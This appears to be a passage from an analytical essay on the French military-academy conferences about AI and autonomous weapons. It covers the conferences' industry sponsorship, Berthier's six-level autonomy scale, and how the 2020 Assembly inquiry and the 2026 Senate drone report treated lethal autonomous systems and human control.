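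Most officers will probably first encounter AI as an adviser. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists Arcadia, a command and control system, among the French forces' current AI projects. Such software can combine many sources and find correlations in more dimensions than a human can grasp, which is useful but makes the result hard for an officer to check. If she has four minutes to choose a route and the software recommends the northern bridge, she can accept the advice or ignore it, and accepting is easier to defend later. The organisers called this a choice by default. They also asked how much detail the software should show her, since a single recommendation hides the weak points and the forty reports behind it would take an hour to read.

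Laurence Kujawa, an ergonomics expert at Nexter, was apparently due to speak on why and how to keep a human in the decision loop, and Lieutenant Colonel Clément Davignon on what commanders of units with robots need, including explanations of what the machines do. Another talk was on how an expressive synthetic voice affects people's acceptance of AI. But a warm, confident voice could make an officer more willing to follow bad advice as well as good, so a flat voice that gave the odds might serve her better.

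The worry behind all this was that officers who are supposed to conduct operations would become specialised operators. In early 2026, De Boisboissel was still asking how a commander can trust a partly autonomous system and knowingly take responsibility for it. The notice for his webinar, in the Trinôme de l’académie de Normandie's *Nouvelles technologies et enjeux de défense et de sécurité nationale* (2026), repeats the 2023 questions almost word for word.

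### Simulated enemies and synthetic data

Officers can practise some of this in a simulator, and the 2024 day dealt with how AI and simulation can improve each other. In an ordinary exercise the simulated enemy follows a script, which trainees soon learn. AI can control an enemy that reacts, like a good computer-controlled character in a video game, so trainees have to think again when they lose vehicles or their mission changes halfway. The instructor can then assess a soldier's tactics, a leader's coordination or a headquarters' procedures. Engineers can also use the same enemy to test a weapon that exists only as a digital model, and find faults in its design or planned use before any field trial.

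Bruno Ricaud, who leads AI work at KNDS France, was to speak about developing robots and their doctrine through simulation and the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden human plays the part of the machine. This lets designers see how soldiers would use a robot, and whether they want it or would prefer it to do something else, before paying to build its software.

Simulation can also help to build AI. Neural networks need many examples, and armies have few pictures of, say, an enemy's newest vehicle half hidden under a tarpaulin. A simulator can generate thousands of such pictures, known as synthetic data, from every angle and label each one correctly because it placed the vehicle in the scene. Engineers can then use the simulator as a test environment to check and certify how the AI behaves.

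The organisers warned that an AI system used to train people can preserve or amplify bias. If the simulated enemy always withdraws when someone attacks its flank, young officers will learn that flank attacks always work. The organisers did not extend the warning to weapons, but bias can arise there in much the same way. If nearly everyone who carries a rifle in the synthetic training images is a fighter, a recognition program will learn to treat a rifle as proof that its carrier is a fighter, and will misidentify armed farmers and hunters.

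A test in the same simulator will probably miss this mistake, since the test has no farmers with rifles either. The program then passes, and the mistake first appears in the field. The remedy is to test on real objects and recordings that were not used in training. Stéphane Jourdain, from the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, was due to give the talk most relevant to this problem, on test benches that run from simulation to physical trials. Two other talks in the same session, one by a KNDS ammunition manager, were about producing more synthetic data.

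### The speakers and the industry partner

The two programmes happen to list 27 speakers each, not counting people who only chaired a session.

| | 2010 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officers | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Industry | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Academics and researchers | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Civilian staff of the defence ministry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 27 |

Some speakers could be counted in two rows. The 2023 officers include a general from the armaments corps, and the 2024 industry speakers include a retired general who spoke for GICAT, the trade association for land defence companies. Even so, the shares of officers and industry speakers each rose from under a quarter to a third, while the share of academics fell from almost a third to just over a fifth in 2024.

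At least five of the thirteen speakers in December 2010 worked on law. Neither later programme describes any speaker as a lawyer or a philosopher, though Doaré, a jurist, chaired a session in 2023. In 2024 the organisers asked participants to consider the legal issues around military data, and a colonel had fifteen minutes to cover the labelling, ownership, storage and interoperability of simulation data. The 2010 meeting was about law, so fewer lawyers were to be expected later. But the saturation attack raises questions of responsibility as much as anything on the 2010 programme did, and a lawyer could have explained how a court would judge the lieutenant at midnight.

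Besides providing sponsorship, Nexter helped organise the study days and supplied speakers. In 2023 Nexter's Ricaud and de Boisboissel were the two scientific organisers, and three of the speakers worked wholly or partly for the company. It also had a stand at lunch for FINDMP, a digital decision aid. The following year, when the company was called KNDS France, Ricaud was again an organiser, three speakers came from the company, and its innovation director chaired the closing discussion.

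Weapon designers have good reason to hear from officers, because they decide early on what an officer will see on the screen and be able to override, and either is expensive to change later. At the 2023 day they could hear from a brigade commander and from staff officers responsible for robots and AI. Late in the day, a panel of officers apparently discussed trust and delegation, and then a panel with Nexter, Naval Group and the defence procurement agency discussed the implications for weapon design.

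The objection is that KNDS France, a company with something to sell, helped to choose the questions. It was showing a decision aid at a meeting about whether officers can judge such systems' advice. Its representatives also helped to write a GICAT report which, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, calls for French land forces to use AI more intensively and describes its deployment as critical. A firm with that view has little reason to ask whether the army should do without a system. Outsiders could hardly raise the point at the 2024 meeting, because CReC Saint-Cyr limited attendance to the military and staff of the armed forces and interior ministries.

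The 2023 questions were hard, though. One was whether the company's products might reduce officers to operators, which a company that only wanted publicity would not have asked. If the partnership biased the study days, it probably did so more through the choice of speakers than the questions.

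## What trace the conferences left in French defence policy and debate

Influence on policy is hard to prove, because French officials, officers and researchers read the same journals and go to the same meetings. The best evidence is a citation of CREC's work or a hearing at which one of its researchers spoke. An author who wrote for both CREC and another institution could have carried ideas between them, but this does not prove that it happened. Similarity between ideas is even weaker evidence, since many people in this debate started from the Greek roots of "autonomy".

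### The National Assembly's inquiry of 2020

The clearest traces are in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2020), by de Ganay and Gouttefarde, two members of the Assembly's defence committee. They spent almost seven months on it and held about thirty hearings. They heard Thierry Berthier, an associate researcher at CREC, and received a written contribution from de Boisboissel. They also heard Ganascia and Brandao, who had both written for CREC's books, but Ganascia spoke as chair of a research ethics committee and Brandao for the French Red Cross.

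Berthier gave them a scale with six levels of automation for armed machines.

| Level | Moving and finding targets | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The operator does both by remote control | The operator fires |
| L1 | The machine copies the operator's movements and aim | The machine fires only when the operator fires at the same target |
| L2 | The machine picks its route from the operator's directions and suggests targets | A human authorises the shot |
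| L3 | The machine moves and acquires targets by itself | A human authorises the shot |
| L4 | As L3 | The machine decides, but a human can deactivate it |
| L5 | As L3 | The machine decides, and a human can stop it only by destroying it |

The deputies took their basic definition of a SALA from Jeangène Vilmer, who then ran IRSEM, the defence ministry's strategic research institute. He had told them that such a weapon chooses and engages a target alone in a changing environment. They then decided that only L5 qualified. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), when de Ganay presented the findings, he added to Jeangène Vilmer's definition that a human can regain control of a SALA only by physically destroying it. That condition comes directly from the bottom row of Berthier's scale. Its inclusion is the strongest evidence that anyone at CREC changed what French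 politicians meant by a SALA.

The two halves don't fit together very well. An L4 weapon chooses its target and fires without human approval, which seems to be enough for Jeangène Vilmer's definition, but it has an off switch and so fails the L5 test. The weapon over the valley would therefore stop being a SALA once its maker added a recall button. The button also needs a working radio link, so an L4 weapon that keeps operating when the enemy jams the link has in practice become L5, although nobody has altered it. At the same meeting, Jacques Marilossian, another deputy, pointed out that jamming could make the drones that will escort France's next fighter uncontrollable, and that making them fully autonomous would be one solution.

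The deputies also described autonomy in their introduction as a system's ability to assign itself a mission, which is close to what Danet and Ganascia had written. But they cited a 2009 book on NASA spacecraft for the notion of a robot that sets its own rules, so this is only a similar idea.

De Boisboissel had proposed a separate category, the semi-autonomous lethal weapon system, or SALSA. The deputies matched it to levels L2 to L4, and de Ganay said in committee that he saw more operational benefit in SALSA than in SALA, especially for defence against swarms and very fast missiles. The term didn't catch on, and a year later it was replaced by the ethics committee's SALIA, which covers many of the same systems. There is no evidence that SALIA came from SALSA.

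The deputies also printed de Boisboissel's flow chart of how a commander decides to switch an armed robot to semi-automatic fire, but they were stricter than he was. They wrote that a commander could in no case hand the decision to fire to an autonomous system. De Boisboissel thought it inevitable that weapons with supervised autonomy over that decision would appear in the coming decades, because they react faster than people, can cope with saturation attacks and do not get tired.

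Berthier published his scale in a journal in May 2019, so it shows the influence of CREC's people more than of its conferences. The conferences had less influence, which came through a special issue collecting the talks of 2016 and 2018 (Centre de recherche des Écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, 2018). The deputies cited this issue for SNIBOT, an armed robot whose software avoids the vital parts of the human body so that it disables people without killing them. They treated SNIBOT as an exception to their view that robots should not make firing decisions in towns.

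They also quoted an article, apparently from the same issue, by Patrick Bezombes, an armaments engineer with the rank of general. He called "autonomous" a misnomer for computer technology, and compared the public to a child who has nightmares after hearing Frankenstein stories. Bezombes had led the work on AI at the joint staff's doctrine centre, and the deputies also heard him in person. In his case, CREC had probably passed the ministry's thinking on to parliament rather than influenced the ministry.

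The deputies cited the 2015 book once, for the view that autonomy is a continuum. They cited Lambert more than any other CREC associate, and his *Ethique et autonomie* (2019) appears in at least four footnotes. Lambert argued there that a machine cannot judge, because judging sometimes means setting a rule aside to save its spirit. The deputies also cited him to counter Alain Bensoussan, a lawyer who wanted to give SALA legal personality. Lambert replied that being responsible means being able to answer for one's acts.

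None of this changed French policy much. France had already presented its narrow definition at the Geneva talks in August 2019, three months before the deputies' inquiry began. The deputies endorsed the government's line of refusing a preventive ban, seeking a political commitment in Geneva and continuing research. CREC's researchers gave them better wording and arguments for that position.

### The Senate's report of 2026

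Six years later, CREC had almost disappeared from the witness list. For *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) heard officers, officials, about twenty companies and a researcher from Ifri, but nobody listed as coming from CREC. Berthier sent a written contribution, but he was listed as a lecturer and drone expert, so the only link to CREC is a shared author. The list also includes no lawyers, philosophers or humanitarian organisations, whereas the deputies had consulted all three. The senators focused more on equipment than on law, which explains part of the difference.

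They concluded that France was not ready for a war of robots. Its forces have "a few thousand" drones, while Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 a day and made 4.5 million in 2025. Le Gleut wanted tens of thousands, enough to absorb a first shock and to train with. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the committee, objected that the drones would be out of date before anyone used them, and preferred to reserve production lines. Perrin has a point, because each side in Ukraine now takes about six weeks to counter the other's new technology. The revised military budget plan for 2024 to 2030 allocates 8.4 billion euros to drones, a little under 2% of defence spending. At the end of 2024 the forces had 31 counter-drone systems and 150 jamming rifles.

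The senators' account of jamming supports the deputies' concern about the off switch. Both sides jam almost all radio and satellite navigation signals in a nearly deserted strip about twenty kilometres wide along the Ukrainian front. Le Gleut described two remedies. One is to steer the drone through the satellite internet network Starlink, which is harder to jam, and the other is to let the drone finish its mission alone once it loses the link. Le Gleut conceded that some actors, including French ones, can already jam Starlink, so the first remedy may not last and armies have a strong reason to choose the second.

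Le Gleut and colleagues therefore recommended that France accept ever more autonomous systems for defence and avoid new rules that would slow it down. To reconcile this with the refusal of SALA, they relied on the term SALIA and on a human "on the loop". They used "on the loop" more loosely than usual, to mean a human who sets the conditions beforehand and then lets the system act more or less alone. Such a weapon could be L4 or L5 on Berthier's scale, depending on whether anyone can still stop it, and the deputies had regarded L5 as what France should refuse.

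The senators argued that SALIA already exist, because nobody can redirect a fire-and-forget missile after launch. Perrin answered that a human picks the missile's target beforehand, whereas a loitering munition can turn back and choose its own. He was right to separate them, because losing control of a missile on its way to a chosen target gives up much less human control than letting a machine look for a target.

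### Officers, institutes and campaigners

The conferences are linked to military and strategic writing mostly through shared authors. Hanon, who edited two of CREC's books, also contributed to *Robotique militaire*, a defence magazine's special issue (Henrotin, Hanon and colleagues, 2010). Antonin Tisseron, a CREC associate, wrote a study for IRSEM in 2012. These publications show that people connected to CREC had readers outside the academy, but not that those readers used ideas from the conferences.

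Similar ideas appear in other French work but may well have come from another source. By 2018 an officer at the École de guerre, the French staff college, had written a thesis on soldiers becoming supervisors who need technical skill more than martial virtue. CREC's organisers raised much the same worry five years later. *Deus ex machina*, Ifri's study of autonomous weapons (de Rochegonde, 2022), takes the same function-by-function view of automation as Bezombes's former doctrine centre, which is a likelier source than CREC.

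Other French institutions also contributed to the debate. The ministry's AI task force produced a strategy in September 2019, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*, which covers military AI as a whole and warns about bias from unrepresentative training data. Noël (2018), in *Intelligence artificielle*, an Ifri study, imagined war continuing after the warrior had disappeared, and the deputies cited him almost as often as Lambert. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique (2020), in a note for the army, found that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were preparing to deploy SALA under supervision. Five months later the deputies used the same abbreviation for something that was still science fiction, a weapon nobody can supervise.

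Éric Trappier, who headed both Dassault Aviation and the aerospace trade association, gave the deputies industry's reassuring view that a machine never decides alone, because any choice it makes follows from a human's programming. This is very close to Ganascia's argument about sorting, but Trappier's company sells combat aircraft. The deputies also heard Stéphane Mayer, who ran both Nexter and GICAT. CREC's industrial partner therefore had access to parliament independently of the study days.

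Campaigners wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that respect for humanitarian law requires the analytical power of a human brain, which no machine would match in the foreseeable future. This argument depends on a forecast and weakens as AI improves. The organisation's other argument, that a machine without compassion should not decide who dies, would still apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

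CREC brought these groups together with the officers who would have to use the weapons, at its conferences or at least in the same book. It also examined how a commander decides when to change a robot's firing mode, which the others mostly did not address. A captain making that decision would get little help from a ministry strategy and none from a campaign for a treaty.

CREC had less success in starting a public debate. *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, from the EGE, a Paris school of economic warfare, attributes the terms of the French debate to Heyns's UN report of 2013 and the AI researchers' open letter of 2015. By then CREC had been holding conferences on the subject for several years. If the school is right, hardly anyone other than specialists had noticed them.

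### An army school as host

No critic seems to have published a case against CREC as a host, but one is easy to make. The army wants to keep its freedom to buy robots, and its own academy chose the questions and the speakers. Nexter also supported the AI study days. Many contributors assumed that research should continue. Several of them defined a SALA so narrowly that a politician could adopt the definition and condemn killer robots without ruling out anything the army was likely to want.

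Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing member of the deputies' inquiry, warned in a dissent printed with its findings that a narrow definition of SALA must not hide the grave misuses possible with the same technology, more broadly defined. He saw a contradiction in promising to limit SALA while promoting military AI, and he wanted precise, internationally recognised red lines. The deputies were also unfair to the campaign against killer robots. They wrote that it favoured definitions broad enough to include remote-controlled drones, yet Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the campaign, had asked in 2015 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

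The school of economic warfare has since proposed that ministries, companies and research centres join in an influence strategy, so that others do not shape the story of military robots for France. The criticism would be much stronger against a centre that joined, since it could hardly keep presenting itself as a neutral host. There is no sign that CREC has joined.

In CREC's defence, future officers have to study these weapons somewhere, and a debate held only among campaigners and academics would not reach them. CREC also published its opponents' views. Its 2015 book includes Fardeau's call for a ban, and the French Red Cross co-organised the 2021 conference. Lambert's 2022 paper for CREC includes a warning that the demands of defence must not make anyone forget the principles of law and ethics. The alternatives to CREC have ties too. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique was writing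 for the army, and Ifri, which answers to no ministry, wrote its 2022 study under a framework contract.

This is a good answer for the books but a weaker one for the AI study days, which listed no lawyers or philosophers as speakers and, in 2024, had no outsiders in the audience. It also does not answer Lachaud's objection, because publishing an opponent's chapter does not broaden a definition.

Parliament has continued to debate autonomous weapons. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records that on 15 July 2026, eight days after the senators filed their report, the Assembly's foreign affairs committee examined a resolution in favour of a binding treaty on these weapons, with both prohibitions and regulations. The Assembly report behind the resolution calls on Europe to lead a diplomatic initiative for "meaningful human control". An early test of that phrase would be whether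 it allows a drone to complete its attack alone after losing its communications link.
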